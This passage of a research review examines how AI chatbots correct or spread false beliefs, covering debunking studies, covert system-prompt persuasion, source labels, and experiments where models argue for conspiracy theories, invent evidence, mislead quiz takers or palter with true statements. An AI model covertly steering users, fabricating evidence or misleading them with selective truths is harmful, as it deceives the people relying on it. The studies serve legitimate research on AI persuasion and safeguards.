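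*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested discernment over four weeks with 67 participants. In each of three phases, participants saw headlines with images, half of them real news and half AI-generated fakes, and judged which were real. They then discussed each item with a chatbot that used GPT-4o and web search. The chatbot supported participants' correct judgements and argued for the right answer when they were wrong. Afterwards, participants judged new items alone.

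The chatbot improved people's accuracy by 21% on average while they were using it. But when they judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, and they had become worse at spotting fakes in particular. Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the chatbot. The participants had good reason to trust it, because the researchers had already removed the items it got wrong.

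The drop appeared only in the tests that participants took after using the chatbot. Their unaided accuracy before using it did not change significantly across phases, although it should have fallen too if the chatbot had damaged their skills. Perhaps people made less effort once they were used to having help, or were tired by the end of a session. Each of these tests had only four new items, so a single mistake changed a person's score by 25 percentage points.

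The study is therefore stronger evidence that the chatbot taught people little than that it made them worse. It also doesn't cover every kind of lesson. Spotting an AI-generated picture is a different skill from judging a medical claim, and this chatbot was used to persuade people of the answer. A chatbot that had people work out the answer themselves might teach them more.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

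In all of these experiments, researchers chose what people would talk about. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what a chatbot could do when people used it for their own purposes. They built one resembling popular commercial chatbots and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After everyone had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks.

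The control group kept the ordinary chatbot. In the covert group, the chatbot had instructions in its system prompt to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. The last group also kept the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

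Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation changed support by 21 percentage points and the covert arguments by 1 point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to argue its position. After five weeks, it had mentioned basic income to only a third of its group. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. A chatbot that corrects false beliefs would face the same obstacle, because the man with the apricot seeds would have to mention them first.

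When the chatbot did mention basic income, its argument took up only 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Hearing more of these short arguments did not seem to make them more persuasive. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many as the third with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more.

Timing probably also explains some of the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, but many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. If the effect of 0.36 faded as much as the opinion changes in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, only about 0.05 would be left after several months, not much more than the covert effect.

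These results are fairly reassuring about slow, unnoticed influence. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect was building up, and people in the covert group partly noticed the influence. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and both would make the attempt easier to detect. But Velez and colleagues point out that even an effect this small could matter in a close election.

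Covert instructions are more worrying when people use a chatbot to check claims, because they have already raised the subject. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had a prompt like the covert one, with instructions to present social media favourably. For the others, it gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later. An undisclosed instruction can therefore have a moderate and fairly lasting effect if users bring up the topic themselves.

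Most conversations offer no such opening on politics. In the last week of September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.5% concerned elections or voting. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so even a small percentage amounts to a large number of conversations.

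## Are people persuaded by the evidence or by the machine?

A chatbot that changes people's minds with evidence is easier to keep in check than one they believe because it is an AI. Other people can look up its claims and point out mistakes, and it should struggle to persuade anyone of something the evidence contradicts. If people defer to the machine, its arguments hardly matter, and it could talk them into a false belief as easily as out of one. The man with the apricot seeds may have changed his mind because he learned about the cyanide or because a computer told him he was wrong, and we can't tell which from the drop in his rating.

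### Four possible explanations

The debunking results could be due to the content of the messages, which answer each person's own reasons.

The results could also be due to source credibility, which is the persuasive effect of who or what delivers a message, apart from its content. Many people judge a machine's messages partly by a rule of thumb about machines, known as a machine heuristic. Someone who assumes that machines are objective may give an AI the benefit of the doubt, and in the 2024 experiment the researchers told participants that they would be talking to a neutral AI. But someone who assumes that machines lack judgement would trust an AI less than a person.

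A third possibility is that the conversation itself persuades people. They may find it easier to admit a mistake to a patient chatbot than to another person, or they may give in after several long replies.

Finally, the way researchers measured belief might exaggerate the change. Participants wrote down their evidence before they rated their belief, and the statement they rated often included that evidence. Suppose the statement is "NASA faked the moon landing, as the waving flag proves." A woman who learns why the flag moved might lower her rating but still think that NASA faked the landing.

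### Taking the conversation apart

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature of the debunking dialogue at a time. In their first study, 1,290 American conspiracy believers each talked with a GPT-4 model in one of eight versions of the experiment. The table shows how far belief fell in each version, in points out of 100.

| Version | Fall in belief |
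|---|---|
| Standard debunking dialogue | 10.9 |
| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI has instructions to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Researchers announce that the AI will try to change the person's mind | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The statement that participants rate leaves out their evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
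| The AI has instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly weakened the effect. The model still told people their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. It often asked people to think of those affected by the events, such as victims of the 9/11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

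This is good evidence that people weren't simply deferring to the AI. People in this group also knew they were talking to an AI, and it told them they were wrong. If that had been enough to persuade them, their belief should have fallen about as far as everyone else's. Even the 3.8-point drop may be partly regression to the mean, which the first study couldn't rule out because it had no control group. In the second study, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had only discussed an unrelated topic.

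The comparison does not fully separate content from source, though. The instruction removed facts, citations and precise detail together, as Costello and colleagues acknowledge. An AI that offers only stories may also seem less knowledgeable, so people may have trusted it less as well as learning less from it.

The similar results in the other seven versions don't prove that the features they changed are irrelevant. Most groups had only about 130 people, and each comparison with the standard dialogue had an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 6 to 7 points. That is more than half of the standard effect, so the study could easily have missed smaller differences. For example, the researchers estimate that announcing the AI's aim weakened the effect by 1.8 points, but the true figure could plausibly range from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5.

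The researchers calculated that each of these versions had at least a 97% probability of keeping at least half the effect. So no single feature is likely to explain most of the change in belief, but several could each contribute a little. The researchers also removed only one feature at a time. If a friendly tone and apparent neutrality can substitute for each other, removing only one would make little difference.

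The second study, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. Compared with an unrelated chat, the standard dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more, and a single message from the AI lowered it by 10.3 points more. The message therefore had about 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a 4.6-point difference between the two, so conversation may help somewhat, but most of the effect doesn't depend on it.

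The single message was still tailored to the person's own belief. A prepared list of facts had much less effect in the studies of the Trump shooting and the Kirk assassination. Those studies concerned different theories, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that facts are much more persuasive when they address a person's actual reasons.

### Which arguments went with a change of mind

Costello and colleagues also had an LLM rate the opening message of each conversation in the first study for 16 persuasion strategies, which they combined into five groups. Belief fell about 4.9 points more for each standard deviation increase in the message's use of facts and rebuttals, and 3.2 points more for the same increase in its use of sources and experts. Building rapport, telling stories and appealing to empathy had no clear association with belief change. These correlations are weaker evidence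 than the comparison between versions.

The result for sources and experts makes it harder to separate the effect of evidence from the effect of trust. When a chatbot cites a government laboratory, it presents evidence but also relies on the reader's trust in the laboratory. Some of the chatbot's persuasiveness may therefore come from the reputations of the institutions it names.

The researchers asked participants whose belief had fallen what they found persuasive. Far more mentioned facts, logic and answers to their own claims than mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. But the question was about "the AI's comments", which invites an answer about content, and people are not always aware of what influenced them. Participants who had not changed their minds complained of shallow arguments and weak evidence, and also of a source that seemed biased or untrustworthy.

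People who said they had already heard many arguments against their theory, or had discussed it with people who disagreed, changed their minds about as much as everyone else. This fits the content explanation less well, because they should have changed less if new information is what persuades people. Perhaps the arguments they had heard before were poor or didn't address their reasons for believing the theory.

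### Calling the AI a human

A more direct test of source credibility is to keep the messages the same and change who people think wrote them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) did this with 955 people. Each had named either a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. All talked with GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert".

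The label made no significant difference. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Making the AI sound more human did not significantly change the result either.

The "expert" label did not say that the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the people in the expert group clearly described a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest didn't write enough to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the conclusion. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), but the conclusion also held when the researchers counted everyone who dropped out as unchanged.

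People may trust an AI and an expert about equally, so equal results for those two labels do not show that labels are irrelevant. Adding a source with no special authority helps test this. In *Artificial Influence*, Goel and colleagues (2025) told some of their 1,690 American participants that they were talking to ChatGPT, others that they were talking to an expert on the topic, and others that they were talking to a fellow survey-taker who disagreed with them. All of them were talking to GPT-4o. The supposed expert was significantly more persuasive than the supposed survey-taker, but the AI labeled as ChatGPT was not. The ChatGPT label also did not work better for people who thought of AI as objective and knowledgeable.

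Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a larger advantage when people believed they were talking to a human. They recruited 554 British and American people with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine, each of whom believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. One group debated it with Claude Sonnet 4. Another group did the same, but thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours.

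Compared with an unrelated chat, the debate lowered belief by 7.9 points when the debate partner was labeled an AI and by 13.8 points when it was labeled a human. The researchers had expected a larger drop with the AI label because they thought people would see an AI as more neutral and less threatening. Instead, participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and a greater threat to their freedom to decide for themselves.

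The gap of about 6 points may be an overestimate. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and those who remained may have been more trusting, and so easier to persuade. Boissin and colleagues kept such people in their main analysis. The gap could also be real. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI advice about their health, and that chatbots have become less trusted as neutral sources since the earlier experiments.

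In all three experiments, the AI did no better when labeled as an AI than when presented as a human, so it is unlikely that debunking chatbots succeed because people revere machines. Ballot and colleagues' result still suggests that people's view of the source can matter a good deal. In Dolan (2025), *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Boissin also said that the label had not mattered in that experiment but that this did not mean it never would.

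### How much trust in AI adds

Participants in the second study of *Just the Facts* and in both parts of the 2024 experiment rated their trust in AI technologies like ChatGPT from 1 to 7 before describing their theories. Costello and colleagues combined the data from these three experiments, which covered 2,594 people. Each extra point of trust was associated with a drop in belief about 2.1 points larger, so the conversation would lower belief by about 8.5 points more in someone who answered 6 than in someone who answered 2.

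This difference is fairly large, but people with little trust in AI also changed their minds. Among those whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the effect was still 10.7 points. Trust therefore seems helpful but not necessary for the chatbot to persuade people. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so we can't be sure that trust itself makes the difference. People who trust AI may also be more willing to change their minds in general.

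*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment that changed people's trust in ChatGPT. The 2,144 American participants each held a belief about the economy that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT tried to correct this belief, some participants read that its training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The more forceful version of this warning also linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party.

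The forceful warning reduced the correction by 28%, and the milder one by 23%. People who read the forceful warning wrote more and argued more. So people's view of the source affected how they dealt with the arguments, but the arguments kept nearly three-quarters of their effect. The same warning lowered general trust in AI chatbots only slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations. Perhaps people care less about whether a source is a machine than about whether it seems to be on the other side.

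### Why labels change trust more than belief

Labels often have clearer effects in studies that ask people about trust than they had in these conversations. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 142 people health information written by either a professional or an LLM, with a source label that was sometimes wrong. People trusted a text more when it was labelled as written by a human professional, but they also trusted the texts the LLM had actually written more than the professionals' texts.

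Labels can also affect how people judge an argument. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people should stick to a traditional fear of snakes because it had saved many lives in Nepal. On a scale from 1 to 5, fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when labeled as written by a human, 2.53 when labeled as written by an AI, and 2.40 without a label. Sound comments received similar ratings under every label. People who saw labels that put a human first finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have read less carefully.

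Fact-checks give a more mixed picture. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how 291 Americans reacted when an AI or human fact-checkers flagged social media posts as false. Participants trusted both about equally. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* explains that they saw AI as objective and accurate but also as lacking human judgement, and that the effects of these two views on trust roughly cancelled out.

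This may be why studies that simply compare AI with humans disagree. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes two large experiments, from 2020 and 2022, in which AI fact-checkers generally reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, mainly among progressives. But *Can professional or AI fact checking protect trust in journalism* (2026), an experiment with 526 people, found that attributing a fact-check to AI did not make it more effective, even among people who strongly believed that machines are objective.

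Labels seem to matter most when people have little else to go on. A short verdict leaves readers to guess how reliable the fact-checker is. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026), people read a brief AI correction of a false claim about gun ownership and crime. When told that the system was 67% accurate, they tended to keep believing the claim if it suited their existing views. This tendency was weaker when they were told it was 97% accurate. A longer correction gives readers arguments they can judge for themselves. Research by Ji and Zhang, described in the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, fits this pattern. An "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset this.

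Labels saying who wrote a political message have little effect when the message makes a full argument, although these experiments measured opinions, not false beliefs. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. The effect did not differ significantly between people told the author was an expert AI, people told it was a human policy expert, and people shown no label, even though 92% of those who saw a label believed it. The study was large enough to detect a difference of about 3 points.

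Arithmetic also helps explain why a label can change trust but barely change belief. Suppose calling a source an AI lowers people's trust in it by half a point on a 7-point scale. A study that asks about trust could easily detect that drop. If each point of trust corresponds to about 2.1 points of belief, as in Costello and colleagues' combined data, the label would change belief by only about 1 point out of 100. Most of these experiments were too small to detect a change of that size.

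People can trust AI less in general and still be persuaded by a particular AI-written article. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a warning about AI lowered general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. Correcting the article's claims did reduce its influence.

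### Evidence that nobody checks

People may respond mainly to facts without verifying them. In *Just the Facts*, the AI cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, for a claim that steel had reached temperatures of up to 1,000°C. Few people know offhand whether the agency reported this, or whether it is true. Someone persuaded by the claim is responding to evidence, but they are also trusting the chatbot to report it accurately.

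The comparison between dialogues with and without facts shows that people want reasons and not just a verdict, but it can't establish whether the evidence or the machine persuades them. A reason that nobody checks can persuade whether or not it is true, and an AI could invent one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political opinions, for example, participants mostly couldn't tell inaccurate claims from accurate ones.

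People often do not check an AI's sources, even when it is easy. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which participants clicked on one or more of an AI's sources only 22–28% of the time. For *When the source is a bot* (2026), Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari watched 30 people use Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023 to answer questions about science, then interviewed them. Some checked whether the chatbot had summarised its sources correctly. But participants also judged sources by whether they recognised the names, and many assumed that the chatbot was right.

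People do take an interest in evidence. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to decide whether to rely on an AI's verdicts about claims, and let them open the evidence behind each verdict in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly rated the evidence as the most useful information. Those who trusted the AI less relied more on the evidence, while those who trusted it more relied on its explanations. People who trust an AI most may therefore be the least likely to check for its mistakes, even though they are the most likely to accept them.

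Other people can at least check a specific claim. A fact-checker who reads that steel reached a certain temperature can look up the figure. A professional fact-checker did check claims from the 2024 experiment, but that person had the transcripts, and ordinary conversations with chatbots are usually private.

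## Can AI spread false beliefs as easily as it corrects them?

The chatbots in the debunking experiments only argued against conspiracy theories, so those experiments could not show whether an AI can also spread false beliefs. Costello and colleagues have since run four experiments, with 3,996 Americans in total, in which the AI argued for a conspiracy theory with about half of the participants.

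### Arguing for and against

To find people who could move in either direction, the researchers asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. Common choices included the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the moon landings, 9/11 and the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Half of the participants then talked to an AI instructed to argue against the theory, and half to an AI instructed to argue for it. Both sets of instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that the information might be inaccurate.

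In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, typically for about five minutes. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it.

Neither figure is exact, because there was no control group, but ordinary changes in people's ratings can't explain why two randomly assigned groups moved almost 26 points apart.

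The second experiment repeated the first with 814 people and the ordinary GPT-4o, which had all of OpenAI's usual safeguards. Again the AI was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, so the safeguards evidently did not stop it from promoting them when instructed to.

Participants also rated the misleading AI as more informative and more collaborative than the debunking AI, and their trust in AI rose more. This may be because an AI that can invent evidence always has something new to offer, and most people would rather hear that their suspicions are justified. High user ratings therefore don't show that a chatbot is accurate, and a company that adjusted its chatbot according to them could end up rewarding it for misleading people.

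Debunking had one advantage in that it produced more very large changes of belief, such as shifts of 40 points or more. This may be because one good fact can rule out a theory, while evidence of a secret plot usually leaves some room for doubt.

The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. Everyone who had talked to the misleading AI then read that it might have used false information, and had a second conversation in which another AI rebutted the first one's claims one by one. Afterwards they typically believed the theory less than they had at the start.

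This is encouraging, but few people misled outside the study will get the same kind of correction. The second AI had a full transcript of the first conversation, including the misleading AI's instructions, which showed it exactly what to correct. Because the researchers rightly corrected everyone straight away, they could not find out how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

### Questions with a known answer

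Raising belief in a conspiracy theory doesn't always spread a false belief. Whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, for example, is still disputed. A quiz avoids this problem because most of its questions have a known answer.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, while others chatted during the quiz with another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly told this partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money for persuading them. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

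| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| Paid human | 78% | 62% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it was truthful and lowered it by 15 points when it was deceptive. Both effects were larger than the human persuaders'.

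Claude's truthful arguments eliminated about 41% of the wrong answers that people would otherwise have given on the quiz, while its deceptive arguments eliminated about 22% of the right ones. The truth had an advantage here, presumably because many people already half knew the answer. Claude may look better at deceiving people than at helping them because people taking the quiz alone got only 30% of the answers wrong, which left less room for improvement than for harm.

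Quiz takers also became warier. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the share of people who followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while human persuaders saw no such decline. Once Claude had argued for a wrong answer on a question where people were confident of the right one, they followed its advice 60% of the time, down from 73% before.

This protection works only for people who know enough to notice the AI's mistakes. Someone who sees that a chatbot has named the wrong capital city can be more careful with its answer about the next one. The man with the apricot seeds asked about something he didn't know, without any quiz questions to test the chatbot on first.

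### What an instruction to be truthful changes

In their third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues again used the ordinary GPT-4o, but they removed the permission to invent evidence and told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. This is a truth constraint, an instruction or trained tendency that limits an AI to accurate claims while it argues.

With the truth constraint, the misleading AI raised belief by only 4.6 points, about a third of the rise in the first experiment. The debunking AI still lowered belief by 11.0 points, so the constraint barely reduced its effect.

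The misleading AI became less persuasive partly because in about 15% of conversations it did not argue for the theory as instructed. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often started out arguing for the theory but began arguing against it as it brought up accurate information. People in these conversations ended up believing the theory less. Even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about 60% smaller than in the first experiment.

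The researchers also used a separate AI with web access to rate the accuracy of the models' claims from 0 to 100. Without the truth constraint, the ordinary GPT-4o's claims averaged 77 when it promoted a theory and 89 when it debunked one. With the constraint, the averages were 90 and 91. GPT-4o could therefore avoid many of its false claims when told to, which suggests that those claims were not mistakes. A truth constraint helps less with unintentional errors, because the model cannot identify which claims to leave out.

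The constraint probably had such uneven effects because the evidence favored one side. An AI can find plenty of accurate material to argue that astronauts landed on the moon, but little to argue that they didn't. If so, a truth constraint should help less where the evidence is thin or mixed, as it was in the first days after the shooting at Trump's rally.

This experiment provides slightly weaker evidence than the first two. The researchers did not register it separately in advance, and its participants were about 11 years younger on average than the earlier ones. The new instructions also both banned false claims and removed an explicit permission to make them, and either change alone might have been enough to produce the result. But if the younger participants had simply been harder to persuade, debunking should also have become less effective, and it didn't.

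### Misleading people with true statements

The truth-constrained AI still raised belief in conspiracy theories a little. It seems to have done this partly by paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

American University's *Insights and Impact* describes a typical case, a viral news story about a doctor who died after getting a vaccine. The vaccine probably didn't cause the death. When millions of people get a vaccine, some will die in the following weeks for unrelated reasons. The story contained no false statement about the death, but many readers would conclude that the vaccine was dangerous.

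A chatbot could do the same with apricot seeds. It could truthfully tell the man that the seeds contain amygdalin, that doctors have tested a drug made from amygdalin on cancer patients, and that his aunt ate the seeds and recovered. It would only have to leave out that the drug showed no benefit and that his aunt had surgery.

Accurate claims therefore don't guarantee an accurate impression. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of misleading conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, belief in the theory rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. Some of this rise may not have come from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The most accurate conversations may have been about theories with some real evidence behind them, such as the laboratory origin of COVID-19, where an honest argument could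 reasonably move an undecided person.

Paltering is harder to catch than lying. A fact-checker who goes through the apricot conversation sentence by sentence will find nothing to correct. Seeing the problem requires knowing what the chatbot left out, which takes more expertise and time. An AI trained on a huge amount of text also has far more true but misleading details to choose from than a human propagandist does. Instructing the AI not to leave out important facts might help, but none of the four experiments tested this.

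### Newer models and what people would post

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, tested four of the most capable models available in the first half of 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4. All had their usual safeguards, and their instructions again allowed them to invent evidence.

Of the four models, only GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth across the models. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had promoted the theories readily, so a company can evidently change this behaviour from one model to the next, and a new version could change it back. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro during the experiment, so the Gemini results cover both versions.

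This experiment also measured what people would say in public. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Five LLMs judged how strongly each post supported or opposed the theory. The researchers combined the two ratings, giving little weight to strongly worded posts that participants were unlikely to share.

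Debunking had a large effect on these posts. It either made them more sceptical of the theory or made people more willing to share sceptical ones. The misleading conversations had little effect, perhaps because people will entertain a conspiracy theory in private but worry about looking foolish if they post it. GPT-5.2's refusals may also explain part of the difference, because the main analysis included people it had refused to mislead.

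If the same thing happens on real social media, corrections would spread further than AI-generated falsehoods, because the people who receive them would pass them on more often. But the posts were imaginary, and we can't draw conclusions from the result about the minority of users who constantly post conspiracy theories and might welcome an AI's help.

### Persuasion and accuracy in politics

Companies and campaigns might also make an AI less accurate without meaning to, by making it more persuasive. The main evidence comes from experiments on political opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 LLMs, covering 707 political issues. The researchers used an AI to check 466,769 of the models' claims, after confirming on a sample that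 its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers.

Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But the most persuasive strategy, telling the model to provide a lot of facts and evidence, made the most persuasive models less accurate. With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. People therefore received about twice as many true claims under the facts-and-evidence instruction, but more than four times as many false ones.

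The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the model, its training or its instructions in other ways.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points out of 100) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Having another AI pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
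| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to make up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The second and third rows concern openly available Llama models, which the researchers could retrain themselves. The two changes that clearly increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. The change that improved accuracy did not make the model significantly more persuasive, but it showed that a model can become more accurate without becoming less persuasive.

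The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. After controlling for the total number of claims in a conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that more inaccurate claims meant more persuasion. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, though this is a weak test because the instruction made its claims only slightly less accurate. More likely, the false claims appeared because a model that tries to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of ones it can state reliably.

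This also fits the results on conspiracy theories. There are usually enough facts to argue for or against a tax policy, so lying adds little. An AI arguing that the moon landing was faked depends much more on invented evidence.

The harder a campaign tries to persuade people with AI, the more it risks misinforming them, even if it doesn't intend to. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal information would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version they tested. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average version.

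Telling a model to stick to the facts does not fully prevent inaccurate claims. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which an AI tried to persuade more than 2,300 people to support a candidate in the 2024 American presidential election. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around elections in Canada and Poland. They told the models to stay factual, and most of the claims were accurate. But in all three countries, and with different models, the AI made substantially more inaccurate claims when it supported right-leaning candidates.

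Vargiu and Nai think the models may contain more information about one side than the other. Some of the gap could also come from the fact-checks, since people often disagree about whether a political claim is accurate. Either way, the same truth constraint can work better for one side than the other, and a voter who talks to only one of the chatbots could not tell.

### Why users can't be the main safeguard

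People can sometimes recognise a misleading AI, as the quiz takers did when they already knew the answer. But they usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and the participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments gave the misleading AI better ratings. People who started with little trust in AI were not consistently better at resisting the misleading conversations while still learning from the accurate ones.

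The model's training and instructions made much more difference. A sentence or two in the prompt removed about two-thirds of the misleading effect without weakening the corrections, and GPT-5.2's training made it refuse almost every time. These safeguards are effective and easy to add, so companies have little excuse for leaving them out.

But whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can remove a truth constraint as easily as add one, and users normally can't see those instructions. Persuasive AI also doesn't have to come from a large company. Hackenburg and colleagues used the reply-picking method to make a small, openly available Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with fairly modest resources could do the same and leave out the truth constraint, so OpenAI's safeguards protect only the people who use OpenAI's models.

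## What happens when the AI's correction is wrong?

Even a chatbot with strict instructions to be truthful makes mistakes, and its wrong answers usually read like its right ones. It can confirm a false claim, so that someone who doubted the apricot seeds buys them after all, or reject a true one, so that someone ignores a warning that a manufacturer has recalled their medicine.

The second mistake, rejecting a true claim, is easy to overlook because people think of fact-checking as a way to catch falsehoods. But it can be the more common mistake, since most of the news people see is true. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true, and a chatbot correctly rejects 90% of the false ones but also rejects 20% of the true ones. It will reject 90 false claims and 180 true ones, so two-thirds of the claims it rejects are true.

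A third mistake is to sound certain when the evidence is unsettled or may change. On 20 October 2026, the American firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been making up survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the New York Times and other organisations had already picked up the firm's numbers, and that AI answers about 15 midterm races had used them. The chatbots could have mentioned that the firm had no track record, though it would be unfair to expect them to spot a fraud that professional poll-watchers missed. A newspaper can print a correction, but someone who asked a chatbot about one of these races in early October will probably never hear that the answer relied on invented data.

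### What ChatGPT's mistakes did to people's beliefs

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, ran one of the first large experiments on this problem. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 published political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw a fact-check from ChatGPT under each one, a third could click to see it, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by people.

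The AI fact-checks came from ChatGPT 3.5, an early model that could not search the web. It was good at rejecting false headlines but rarely confirmed true ones.

| Headlines | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

A later reanalysis, *Beyond AI advice* (2026), counts the unsure answers as wrong, which makes ChatGPT's accuracy only 52%.

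DeVerna and colleagues found that ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly change people's discernment, measured as the share of true headlines they believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. The share of people who believed a headline fell by about 13 percentage points when ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, and rose by about 9 points when its answer about a false headline was uncertain. Those uncertain answers often began with a statement that the story was possible, which some people may have taken as a mild endorsement.

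ChatGPT rejected only four true headlines and was unsure about only two false ones, so a different set of headlines could have given quite different figures for these two effects.

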